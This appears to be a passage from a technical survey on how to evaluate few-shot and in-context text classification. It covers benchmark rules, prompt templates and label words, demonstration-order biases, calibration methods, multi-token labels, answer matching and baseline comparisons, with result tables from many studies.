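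On AG News, Llama 3-8B scored 84.1% with random demonstrations and 89.7% with demonstrations chosen by the selector. Qwen 2.5-7B scored 80.4% and 89.4%, respectively. These gains come from the labels that trained the selector, so they aren't evidence that either language model can learn more from four examples.

Other recent methods also use more labelled data than the few examples they select. *Meta-Sel* (2026) trains a scoring function on labelled intent data and ranks the full pool of candidates for every query. *You Only Edit Once* (2026) at least reports its pool sizes, with 5,452 examples for one dataset (evidently all of TREC's training questions) and a balanced sample of 10,000 for another. It also gives every selection method the same pool, which makes the comparison fair. Image classification has a similar problem. According to *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*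 (2026), the standard few-shot protocol for CLIP "quietly assumes labelled data beyond the K shots".

Retrieval is a sound technique, and a bank with years of sorted customer messages should use them. The reported shot count should be the size of the pool, so retrieval from a pool of 50 labelled examples is 50-shot learning. Milios and colleagues report it this way on Banking77, where their "10-shot" counts the examples in the pool, not those in the prompt.

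### Benchmarks that limit the labels

Two benchmarks from 2021 build these restrictions into their rules. *FLEX*, by Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, covers 20 datasets, including MR, CR, Subj, TREC and SNLI. It provides no validation set or unlabelled texts for the tasks used in testing. Each test is an "episode", a small training set with its own test items. The number of training examples is drawn separately for each class, from one to five, so methods can't depend on a balanced set or a known K. A TREC episode has between 6 and 30 training examples and might include five questions about places but only one about abbreviations.

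Each dataset has 90 such episodes and another 90 with no examples. Every method gets the same episodes, so a tester can compare two methods episode by episode, which makes small differences easier to detect.

Bragg and colleagues keep two leaderboards, one for models that go straight from general pretraining to the test episodes and one for models that are first trained on other labelled datasets, such as SST-2 and MNLI. Perez and colleagues treat this extra training as a separate setting, which shouldn't be compared directly with true few-shot learning. The second leaderboard allows training on SST-2 and tests on MR, so unless someone removes the sentences that the two datasets share, a model may already have been trained on MR's test sentences with their labels.

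Alex, Lifland and colleagues designed *RAFT* to resemble the situation of someone who needs a classifier for real work. It has 11 tasks in which people had a practical reason to label texts, such as spotting complaints in tweets or finding reports of drug side effects. Each task has 50 labelled examples in total, which the organisers chose at random, and no validation set. Fifty is roughly the number that users of Elicit, a research tool, were willing to label for a task with a few thousand texts.

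Entrants get the instructions that human labellers received and may search the web. They may also use the unlabelled test texts, so a model may have seen those texts before it is scored on them. Entrants submit only their predictions, which the benchmark scores once a week to limit what they can learn from repeated attempts.

To get a human baseline, Alex and colleagues gave crowd workers the same 50 examples and instructions. Five workers labelled each of 100 test items per task, and their most common answer counted. GPT-3 received the instructions and between 5 and 50 of the examples, chosen for similarity to the text. Alex and colleagues tuned the prompt by leave-one-out cross-validation on the 50 examples, while acknowledging that this isn't robust with so few. The scores are macro-F1:

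| Method | All 11 tasks | Banking77 | Legal rulings | Screening papers for a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.735 | 0.607 | 0.917 | 0.468 |
| GPT-3 with examples | 0.627 | 0.299 | 0.937 | 0.516 |
| Classifier on word-sequence counts | 0.514 | 0.023 | 0.838 | 0.506 |
| Always the most frequent class | 0.331 | 0.000 | 0.337 | 0.493 |
| GPT-3 without examples | 0.292 | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.027 |

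The workers beat GPT-3 on eight of the 11 tasks. Their lead was largest on Banking77, where at least 27 of the 77 intents have no example among the 50 provided. GPT-3 was slightly better at recognising statements that overrule an earlier court decision, and on screening papers the workers did worse than they would have by giving the same answer every time. These two tasks require legal knowledge or careful use of detailed criteria, so experts would probably score higher. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its gap to the workers doesn't show how current models would compare with them.

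Without examples, GPT-3 did worse on average than always predicting the most frequent class. The 50 labels made a large difference on these tasks, whereas Llama 3-8B gained almost nothing from demonstrations on SST-2.

RAFT only partly prevents entrants from using extra labels. The organisers keep the test labels off the benchmark's site, but the labels for nine of the 11 tasks are public elsewhere. Alex and colleagues discourage entrants from looking for them and rely on the search being inconvenient.

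## Writing the prompt and reading off the answer

After drawing the examples, the tester has to choose a template and label words, order the demonstrations, and decide how to turn the model's output into a class. Any one of these choices can change a score by several points, and some can change it by tens of points, even when the model and labelled data stay the same.

### From label word to class

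Only the label words count towards the prediction, so the tester gets class probabilities by dividing the probability of each label word by their total:

P(y | x) = P(M(y) | D, x) / Σ P(M(y′) | D, x)

Here x is the text, D the demonstrations and M(y) the label word for class y, and the sum runs over every class y′. On SST-5, Gao and colleagues use the label words "great", "good", "okay", "bad" and "terrible". Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 0.08, 0.12, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.25, gives class probabilities of 0.32, 0.48, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. The prediction is "positive", the class of "good", although the model assigned three quarters of its probability to words other than the five labels.

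Dividing the label words' probabilities by their total never changes which class scores highest, but the tester's choice of words can. If "good" stands for "positive" and "great" for "very positive", a model that writes "good" more often than "great" in almost any context will tend to favour "positive" over "very positive", whatever the review.

### Choosing the words and the template

Gao and colleagues tested how much the label words matter on SST-2. They kept the template "It was ___." and 16 training examples per class, and changed only the two label words. The last column gives the standard deviation over five draws of training examples.

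| Word for positive / negative | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5% | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5% | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2% | 6.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning, no label words | 81.4% | 3.8 |

Words that fit the classes do best, and swapping "great" and "terrible" lowers the score by 9.5 points. Training then has to undo what the model already associates with those words, and 32 reviews are evidently not always enough. The five-point gap between "cat / dog" and "dog / cat" is odd, since neither word is related to the quality of a film. RoBERTa may associate "cat" slightly more with praise. But with a spread of 5.4 points over only five draws, one or two bad draws could also account for most of the gap.

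The template mattered more on SNLI, where the model has to relate two sentences.

| Template | Words for entailment / neutral / contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| premise? ___, hypothesis | Yes / Maybe / No | 77.2% |
| premise. ___, hypothesis | Yes / Maybe / No | 76.2% |
| premise? ___ hypothesis | Yes / Maybe / No | 74.9% |
| premise hypothesis ___ | Yes / Maybe / No | 65.8% |
| hypothesis? ___, premise | Yes / Maybe / No | 62.9% |
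| premise? ___, hypothesis | Maybe / No / Yes | 60.6% |
| Standard fine-tuning | none | 48.4% |

Changing the punctuation lowered the score by one to two points, moving the blank to the end lowered it by 11, and swapping the sentences lowered it by 14. A tester could hardly have guessed the last result, because the worse order, "There are animals outdoors? Yes, two dogs are running through a field.", sounds at least as natural as the better one, "Two dogs are running through a field? Yes, there are animals outdoors." Logan and colleagues likewise found that templates written by intuition did worse than published ones.

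Many models also can't use the best SNLI template. RoBERTa fills a blank using the words on both sides of it, but GPT-3 and its successors predict each word only from the words before it, so their templates must put the answer last. A comparison between the two kinds of model therefore usually compares two templates as well.

Gao and colleagues also automated the choice of label words. For each class, they listed the words that RoBERTa found most likely in the blank across that class's training examples. They then tried combinations of these words, fine-tuned with the most promising ones and kept the combination that scored best on the small development set. Combined with a similar search for templates, this method matched or beat their hand-written prompts. Searching the whole vocabulary would have been riskier, because with 16 examples per class some words fit the labels by chance.

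### Templates that describe the wrong task

If models treat a template as an instruction, as people often do, a template that describes the wrong task should make them perform worse. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tests this with more than 30 templates written for RTE.

| Kind of template | Wording placed between the premise and the hypothesis |
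|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | Nothing |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to the largest GPT-3. GPT-3 was given the examples in its prompt, while the smaller models were trained on them. Another model, T0, was instruction-tuned, meaning it had been trained on many tasks phrased as written prompts. Its training data included no inference datasets, such as RTE.

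Webson and Pavlick found that models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, for every model and every number of examples they tried. Templates with no wording generally did far worse. Each model did clearly worse with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template, but which kind varied between models.

T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, scored 78% on RTE with no examples in the prompt, whether the template gave a proper instruction or asked if the text was grammatical. RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

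The label words had a much larger effect. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy by 22.2 points. Even "agree" and "disagree" made learning much slower than "yes" and "no". A silly template with "yes" and "no" often beat a sensible one with "cat" and "dog". With arbitrary word pairs, many models struggled to reach 60% accuracy after 64 examples.

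On SST-2, Gao and colleagues found that using "cat" and "dog" as the label words barely lowered accuracy, probably because RoBERTa could already tell good reviews from bad ones. But for inference, the words "yes" and "no" after a pair of sentences are probably much of what prompts the model to do the task.

These results undercut the idea that a good score shows a model following its instructions, but they don't show that models ignore wording, since null and misleading templates did worse than the rest. Webson and Pavlick also point out that accuracy can't measure understanding directly. A person who saw 16 pairs of sentences with sensible yes/no answers would answer the question that the examples imply, even if they perfectly understood the odd one in the prompt. This explains the results with examples, but not the 78% that T0++ scored without any.

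Another reply is that the models were too small or too old. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did about equally well with every kind of template except the null ones. Instruction tuning looks more promising. Without examples, the instruction-tuned T0++ was the only model that was significantly more accurate with instructive templates than with every other kind.

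Newer models do gain from better wording, at least where label names don't convey the conventions behind the labels. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested open models on SciCite, a dataset that sorts citations in scientific papers by whether they give background, refer to a method or compare results. They compared a minimal instruction with a prompt that defined every label. With three demonstrations in total, the definitions raised macro-F1 by 0.095 in one model and 0.028 in the other. Part of the gain may come from the example sentence that the longer prompt also gave for each label. But adding the papers' abstracts and author lists to the three-demonstration prompt significantly lowered the SciCite scores.

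### Synonyms that split the probability

Label words also compete for probability with words that mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, so a wrong option can score higher than the right one.

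The same can happen with a review. Suppose the review is warm and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.20, "wonderful" 0.10, "great" 0.05 and "bad" 0.08. The three positive words total 0.35, but if the label words are "great" and "bad", the prediction is negative.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the text:

score(y) = P(M(y) | prompt with the text) / P(M(y) | end of the template alone)

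Suppose "great" has a probability of 0.05 after the review and "It was", but 0.02 after "It was" alone, while "bad" has 0.08 in both cases. Dividing the first probability by the second gives "great" a score of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 and "bad" a score of 0.08/0.08 = 1, so the prediction becomes positive.

These are their zero-shot accuracies for GPT-3 with 175 billion weights:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Corrected |
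|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| SST-5 | 27.0% | 29.6% |
| AG News | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| TREC | 47.2% | 58.4% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 64.3% |
| CommitmentBank | 48.2% | 50.0% |

The correction's effect varies a lot with the model, so a tester can't assume that it will help on a given dataset. On TREC, it raised the score of the version with 2.7 billion weights from 29.4% to 57.2%, but lowered that of the 13-billion version from 34.0% to 32.4%. The division also cancels any general preference for common words, so the gains don't all come from synonyms.

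### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the demonstrations can decide the result, though someone running a test for the first time would probably not think about it. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four SST-2 reviews and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every possible order of each set. Reordering the same four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

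Swapping the order of two example reviews cut the model's score from 88.5% to 51.3%. The higher score came from putting a negative review of a Disney sequel before a positive review of an independent film. Adding more examples didn't reliably help, and the scores still varied widely with 16 of them.

Zhao and colleagues trace the variation to three biases.

Majority label bias is a preference for whichever label appears most often in the prompt. It explains why one example can be worse than none. On DBpedia, the small GPT-3 averaged 36.0% accuracy without examples and 25.9% with one, because it kept predicting the class of that example.

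Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. When two positive reviews came before two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". With three positive reviews followed by a single negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so recency can outweigh the majority label.

Common token bias is a tendency to predict words that were frequent in the training text. DBpedia's 14 classes are equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, GPT-3 tended to predict label names more often if they were more frequent on the web (correlation 0.67).

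All three biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in the same direction for every text. With one SST-2 prompt, the model gave most reviews more than a 50% chance of being positive, so it wrongly labelled many negative reviews as positive. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for a positive label from 50% to 68%, accuracy reached 94%, because the model's probabilities already separated most positive reviews from negative ones.

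### Calibrate before use

Finding the right dividing line normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimate it without any by keeping the whole prompt, including its demonstrations and template, and putting "N/A" where the review would go. With nothing to classify, an unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50%. With the two demonstrations "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", GPT-3 gave it 61.8%.

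Their method, contextual calibration, divides each class probability by the probability that the class gets for the empty input. Take a review that the model scores as 60% positive and 40% negative:

- Positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97
- Negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05

Rescaled to add up to one, the two values become 0.48 for positive and 0.52 for negative, so the prediction changes from positive to negative. With two classes, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for calling a review positive from 50% to 61.8%, which is the probability the model gives to positive when there is no review. This review's original probability was below that threshold.

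Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six classification datasets. These are their accuracies for the GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, with the number of examples counted in total and the four-example scores averaged over five random sets:

| Dataset | No examples, raw | No examples, corrected | Four examples, raw | Four examples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.9% | 73.9% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
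| DBpedia | 22.0% | 59.7% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| TREC | 47.4% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| CommitmentBank | 30.4% | 48.2% | 45.2% | 60.7% |
| SST-2 | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| RTE | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

Without examples in the prompt, calibration helps most on the two topic datasets, DBpedia and AG News, where it adds 30 points or more. On SST-2, the large model had little bias left to remove once it had four examples. Calibration barely helps on RTE, but it adds more than 15 points on CommitmentBank, the other inference dataset. It can also make scores vary less across sets of examples. On AG News with four examples, the standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

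The 43.9% on AG News is much lower than the 75.4% that Holtzman and colleagues got from a GPT-3 of the same size, also without examples or correction. The difference is most likely due to the template. If so, better wording raised accuracy about as much as calibration did, and part of calibration's apparent gain came from starting with a poor prompt.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of empty input. For SST-2 with one example, it was 66.5% uncorrected, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues average over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. They chose this combination because it did best on AG News, then used it unchanged on the other datasets. The labels used to make that choice are not included in the "zero-shot" and "four-shot" counts.

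Calibration takes little compute when every test text follows the same demonstrations, because the tester runs the empty input only once. It takes much more when a retrieval method picks new demonstrations for each text, because the bias changes with the prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that re-estimating the bias for every text can be too slow, while a single fixed estimate misses the part of the bias that comes from the demonstrations.

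### Whether later models still have these biases

The order of demonstrations matters less than it did in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Order Matters*, 2025) drew ten sets of demonstrations per dataset, with two examples per class, and ran each set in ten random orders. They compared the standard deviation from reordering one set with that from changing the set. The figures below are averages over several datasets, in percentage points.

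| Model | Reordering | Changing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

By comparison, the small GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of about ten points across sets of four examples. The balanced prompts, which rule out majority label bias, may account for some of the improvement. On AG News, order still matters as much as the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for each. Two runs on that dataset that differ only in order will typically be about three points apart, which is more than many new methods gain.

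Li and colleagues also tried picking a good order in advance. They scored 128 random orders on a labelled development set, and the highest-scoring one reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set. The method needed about 250 development examples to work well. An AG News prompt contains eight demonstrations, so picking the order this way uses about 258 labels in total.

Order also matters when testers save money by putting several test texts in one prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) placed texts with different labels at set positions in these batches. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was substantial, and larger than the variation from choosing different texts. Classifying one text per prompt avoids the problem.

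### Measuring the bias directly

Accuracy is a poor guide to label bias, because a correction can raise it and leave much of the bias in place. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, therefore measured the bias itself, in ten models on 279 tasks. Their BiasScore looks at probabilities. It averages the probability that the model gives each label, with all classes weighted equally, and measures how far the averages are from an even split:

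BiasScore = ½ Σ | average probability of y − 1/(number of classes) |

The other measure, called RSD, is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, divided by the overall accuracy.

BiasScore and RSD are both necessary. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every text in a balanced yes/no test has a BiasScore of only 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so its accuracy is 100% on one class and 0% on the other, and its RSD is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

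Every Llama 2 model that Reif and Schwartz tested had a relative standard deviation (RSD) of accuracy across classes of 0.6 or more with two demonstrations or none. Eight demonstrations lowered it to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Larger and instruction-tuned models had more even accuracy across classes, but the average probabilities they gave the classes were often further from equal.

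Contextual calibration gave little or no gain on these tasks, and it made the bias of instruction-tuned models worse. Reif and Schwartz suspect that inputs like "N/A" were rare in these models' training, so the response to one is a poor guide to the response to a real text. They instead run leave-one-out cross-validation on the demonstrations and use the averaged label probabilities in place of those for the empty input. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this beat the other calibration methods on both accuracy and bias, and it needs no labeled examples beyond the demonstrations.

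Not all of the 2021 findings carried over. In two-class tasks with eight demonstrations, an uneven mix of labels had little effect until more than three quarters of the demonstrations came from one class. The choice of demonstrations mattered far more. With five sets of demonstrations to choose from, the smallest Llama 2 averaged an F1 of 0.565 using the best set for each task and 0.355 using the worst. Sets that gave poor scores also tended to give lopsided ones.

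In extreme cases a model gives the same answer whatever the text. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of eight or nine billion weights for this. When the label words were "positive" and "negative" and the prompt had eight demonstrations that alternated between the classes, Llama 3 answered "positive" 91% of the time and Qwen3.5 88%. Llama 3's accuracy stayed near 50%. The label words "strong" and "weak" worked for all five models, but "circle" and "square" worked for none, because every model almost always answered "circle".

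A model can score 50% on a balanced test by always answering "positive" or by guessing at random, and these problems need different fixes. Counting how often the model gives each answer is enough to tell them apart.

These results look worse than those most tests would give. Krishna Kumar (2025, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*) got 92.5% on SST-2 from Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, with eight demonstrations and the labels "POS" and "NEG". The prompt began by stating the task and the two labels, while Guo and Yuan's prompts contained only sentences, each followed by "Answer:" and a label word. An opening instruction may be enough to prevent the collapse, though the two tests also differ in their label words and other details.

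Guo and Yuan then tried to repair the collapsed cases with standard corrections. They applied these to the log-odds of the two label words:

log-odds(x) = log [ P(positive word | x) / P(negative word | x) ]

Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 collapsed cases, and a version of the correction for competing synonyms repaired 4. Batch calibration brought all 45 back to balanced answers and restored the accuracy of 36. It averages the log-odds over all the test texts and subtracts that average from each text's log-odds. If the average is +2, a review at +1.5 ends up at −0.5 and counts as negative.

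However, batch calibration needs all the test texts at once, and it pushes the predictions towards an even split between the labels. The push does little harm on SST-2, which is close to evenly split. On a set of customer messages where nine in ten are complaints, the same correction could turn many correct answers into wrong ones.

### Label names longer than one token

The formulas so far treat each label word as a single unit, but models read and write tokens, and many label names take several. Some evaluation code uses only the first token. On SST-5, this makes "very positive" and "very negative" identical, since both begin with "very". On TREC, it reduces "Abbreviation" to "Ab", which could also start "About" or "Ability". Replacing the names with single words, as Gao and colleagues do with "great" and "terrible", avoids the problem on datasets with few labels, but it doesn't work for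 the 77 intents of Banking77.

Alternatively, you can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a name, but then long names tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B predicted short Yahoo Answers categories such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

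Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities is a common fix, but it creates the opposite error by favoring long labels with predictable endings. Suppose a model reads a question about a sore knee and gives "Health" a probability of 0.10. It gives the first token of "Business & Finance" 0.09 and the other two 0.95 and 0.98, because hardly anything else could follow. The product is 0.084, so "Health" wins narrowly. The geometric mean is 0.44, so "Business & Finance" wins easily.

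Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine the geometric mean with calibration by dividing each label's mean by the mean it gets for an empty input. If the empty input gives "Business & Finance" 0.42 and "Health" 0.08, the corrected scores are 0.44/0.42 = 1.05 and 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, so "Health" again has the higher score.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five demonstrations in total, and report macro-F1:

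| Dataset | Raw probability | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83.8 | 85.3 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| Yahoo Answers | 61.3 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| DBpedia | 83.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| TREC, fifty classes | 28.2 | 29.3 | 33.8 |
| Banking77 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

The calibrated method gains up to 22 points on datasets with many or long labels but loses four to six on AG News and SST-5, where five demonstrations already cover every class. Calibrating without first allowing for label length left macro-F1 at 1.0 or below on Banking77 and DBpedia, because it penalised short names so heavily that the model picked long ones almost regardless of the text.

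No scoring rule is best on every dataset, but a tester who tries them all and keeps the highest-scoring one for each dataset is tuning on the test labels. It is safer to choose one rule in advance, based on the form of the labels, and to report the raw score beside the corrected one.

### Answers that match no label

Many tests let the model write its answer and then look for a label in the text, instead of comparing the probabilities of the label words. This is how people use chat models, but the model's answer may not match any of the labels.

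Krishna Kumar's study, mainly about flipped labels, shows how much the handling of such answers can affect accuracy. Each model wrote up to three tokens, and the code mapped the first word to a label, leaving the item out of the accuracy calculation if no label matched. The table gives the zero-shot results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, then the accuracy over all items if every unmatched answer were wrong, and if every one were right. MRPC is a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases.

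| Dataset | Reported accuracy | Unmatched answers | All unmatched wrong | All unmatched right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.0% | 12.9% | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| IMDb | 92.4% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 93.3% |
| MRPC | 69.2% | 7.1% | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| SST-2 | 90.4% | 0.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

On AG News, the model gave a readable and correct label for about 66% of the articles. The 76% score covers only the 87.1% of answers that were readable, and 0.871 × 0.760 = 0.662. IMDb looks easier than SST-2 in the reported scores, but the model scores nine points lower on IMDb when unreadable answers count as wrong.

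The test setup may have caused some of the unmatched answers. Krishna Kumar's code cut zero-shot inputs to 512 tokens by removing text from the start of the prompt, where the instruction was. For a long IMDb review, this would have removed the sentence that asks for "POS" or "NEG", which would explain many of the 12.2%. Truncation can't explain the unmatched answers on AG News, where the articles are short.

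Leaving out unmatched answers also distorts the effect of demonstrations, because demonstrations show the model the answer format, among other things. With eight demonstrations, the same model reached 85.6% on AG News, a reported gain of 9.6 points. If the demonstrations also made every answer readable, the gain measured across all articles would be about 19 points, and roughly half of it would come from learning the answer format.

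Guo and Yuan count answers that match no label word as wrong. With "right" and "left" as label words and few demonstrations, between 45% and 74% of Qwen3.5's answers were neither word. They also found that some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, divide "toxic" into "to" and "xic". Code that checks only the first token then rejects correct answers, so Guo and Yuan match against the full text of the answer.

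On Banking77 and CLINC150, Milios and colleagues let the model write any label and use a separate similarity model to find the closest real one, so they never reject an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this makes the score depend partly on the similarity model, which can pick the wrong intent when the language model was nearly right. The similarity model could also match a vague answer to the correct label.

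Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, make the matching even harder, since their output may mention several labels before the final one. They may not be worth using for this kind of task. On the citation datasets, Bezerra and Amancio found that reasoning models were no more accurate than models that answered directly, and took between 22 and 653 times as long per request.

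A tester should count unmatched answers as wrong in the main score, and report their share and the exact matching rule beside it. Reading a few dozen of them also helps show why they didn't match. If the model writes "Tech" for "Technology", the rule should be more lenient, but a summary of the article instead of a label is a real failure. But the tester should settle the rule on the drawn training examples before running the test set, because changing it after seeing the test answers means tuning it on test data.

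## Comparing the score with baselines and its margin of error

RoBERTa-large scored 84.8% on TREC after prompt-based fine-tuning on 16 questions per class. A tester needs baseline scores to tell how much of that accuracy came from the 96 training questions, and a margin of error to tell how much the score would vary with different training questions.

### How much the examples added

The majority baseline and the zero-shot score show where the model started, and the score after training on the full training set gives a rough idea of what the labels allow. If the majority baseline counts as 0% and full training as 100%, any other score covers a share of the distance between them:

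share = (score − majority baseline) / (full-training score − majority baseline)

Gao and colleagues published all the RoBERTa-large scores needed for this comparison. The few-shot column below gives scores for prompt-based fine-tuning with hand-written templates and 16 examples per class, averaged over five draws of the examples. The model dates from 2019, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

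| Dataset | Majority | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Full training | Share, zero-shot | Share, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50.0 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 90.8 | 75% | 91% |
| CR | 50.0 | 79.5 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 75% | 102% |
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 74% | 95% |
| MPQA | 50.0 | 67.6 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 47% | 92% |
| SST-5 | 23.1 | 35.0 | 47.4 | 58.7 | 33% | 68% |
| MNLI | 32.7 | 50.8 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 32% | 62% |
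| SNLI | 33.8 | 49.5 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 27% | 74% |
| TREC | 18.8 | 32.0 | 84.8 | 97.4 | 17% | 84% |
| Subj | 50.0 | 51.4 | 91.2 | 97.0 | 3% | 88% |
| RTE | 52.7 | 51.3 | 69.1 | 80.9 | −5% | 58% |

Even in 2020, SST-2 was a poor test of learning from examples. RoBERTa had covered about three quarters of the distance before it saw a labelled review, and 32 reviews added 21% of the distance. Examples added 67% on TREC and 85% on Subj, though on Subj they may have taught the model little more than the difference between two writing styles. The largest share of the distance remained on the inference datasets and SST-5. When Gao and colleagues kept adding examples on SNLI, standard fine-tuning caught up with their method only at about 256 examples per class, or 768 in total.

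A low zero-shot share doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill, because the template may not have conveyed the task. The TREC template was just a blank, a colon and the question, with "Expression" as the word for the abbreviation class, and few people would guess from these that the task was to sort questions into six classes.

The full-training score isn't an upper limit either. On CR, prompt-based fine-tuning on 32 sentences beat standard fine-tuning on all 1,775, so its share of the full-training score exceeds 100%. With the same method and number of examples, BERT-large scored 59.2% on SNLI and RoBERTa scored 77.2%, so 18 points of RoBERTa's few-shot score came from its earlier training.

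### What current models leave for the examples

Newer models start much closer to the maximum score. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They gave Jev no demonstrations and used one template per dataset, which they tried on 20 training or validation items and then left unchanged. They sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B.

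The last column below gives a score from a model that used many labels. The SST-2, MR and SST-5 scores are the full-training results from Gao and colleagues. The IMDb and AG News scores are for a fully trained RoBERTa and come from *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026). The ANLI score is the average over the three rounds for a RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained partly on ANLI. The Banking77 score is for LLaMA 2 when Milios and colleagues gave it 770 labelled messages.

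| Dataset | Items in the zero-shot tests | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Model with many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| MR | 1,066 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| SST-5 | 2,210 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 94.6 |
| ANLI, all rounds | 3,200 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
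| Banking77 | 3,076 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 67.0 | 92.1 |

On the three two-class sentiment datasets, the zero-shot models match or beat the fully trained RoBERTa, so adding examples can barely improve the scores. SST-5 scores also have little room to improve, although they are much lower. Jev, Qwen3.8-27B and the fully trained RoBERTa all score between 57% and 59%, which suggests that the labels limit the score. Jev's errors there are mostly small. When Deußer and colleagues weighted the five classes by Jev's probabilities, the result was off by half a class on average, and its rank correlation with the labels was 0.85.

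Examples could still improve Jev's accuracy on AG News and Banking77. Jev is six points behind the trained model on AG News, even though its prompt described each topic in a sentence, and 12 points behind on Banking77. On ANLI, Jev's accuracy falls from 81.4% in the first round to 74.0% in the second and 67.7% in the third. Its third-round score is still far above the 44.4% that the 2019 RoBERTa scored after training on ANLI itself.

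Deußer and colleagues did not test TREC, DBpedia, SNLI, MNLI, RTE or CommitmentBank. On TREC, Song and colleagues measured 96.0% for Qwen3.8-Flash with four retrieved demonstrations, which is 1.4 points below a fully trained RoBERTa. On DBpedia, Valdes Gonzalez measured a macro-F1 of 98.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples and 99.4 for a fully trained BERT.

### When the same dataset isn't the same test

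Valdes Gonzalez also compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are both now several releases old. The table gives accuracy, with the zero-shot score first.

| Dataset | Best fully trained model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.8 | 96.1, then 96.2 | 96.5, then 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.5 | 87.0, then 90.5 | 91.8, then 94.5 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 88.0, then 89.7 | 91.4, then 90.6 |

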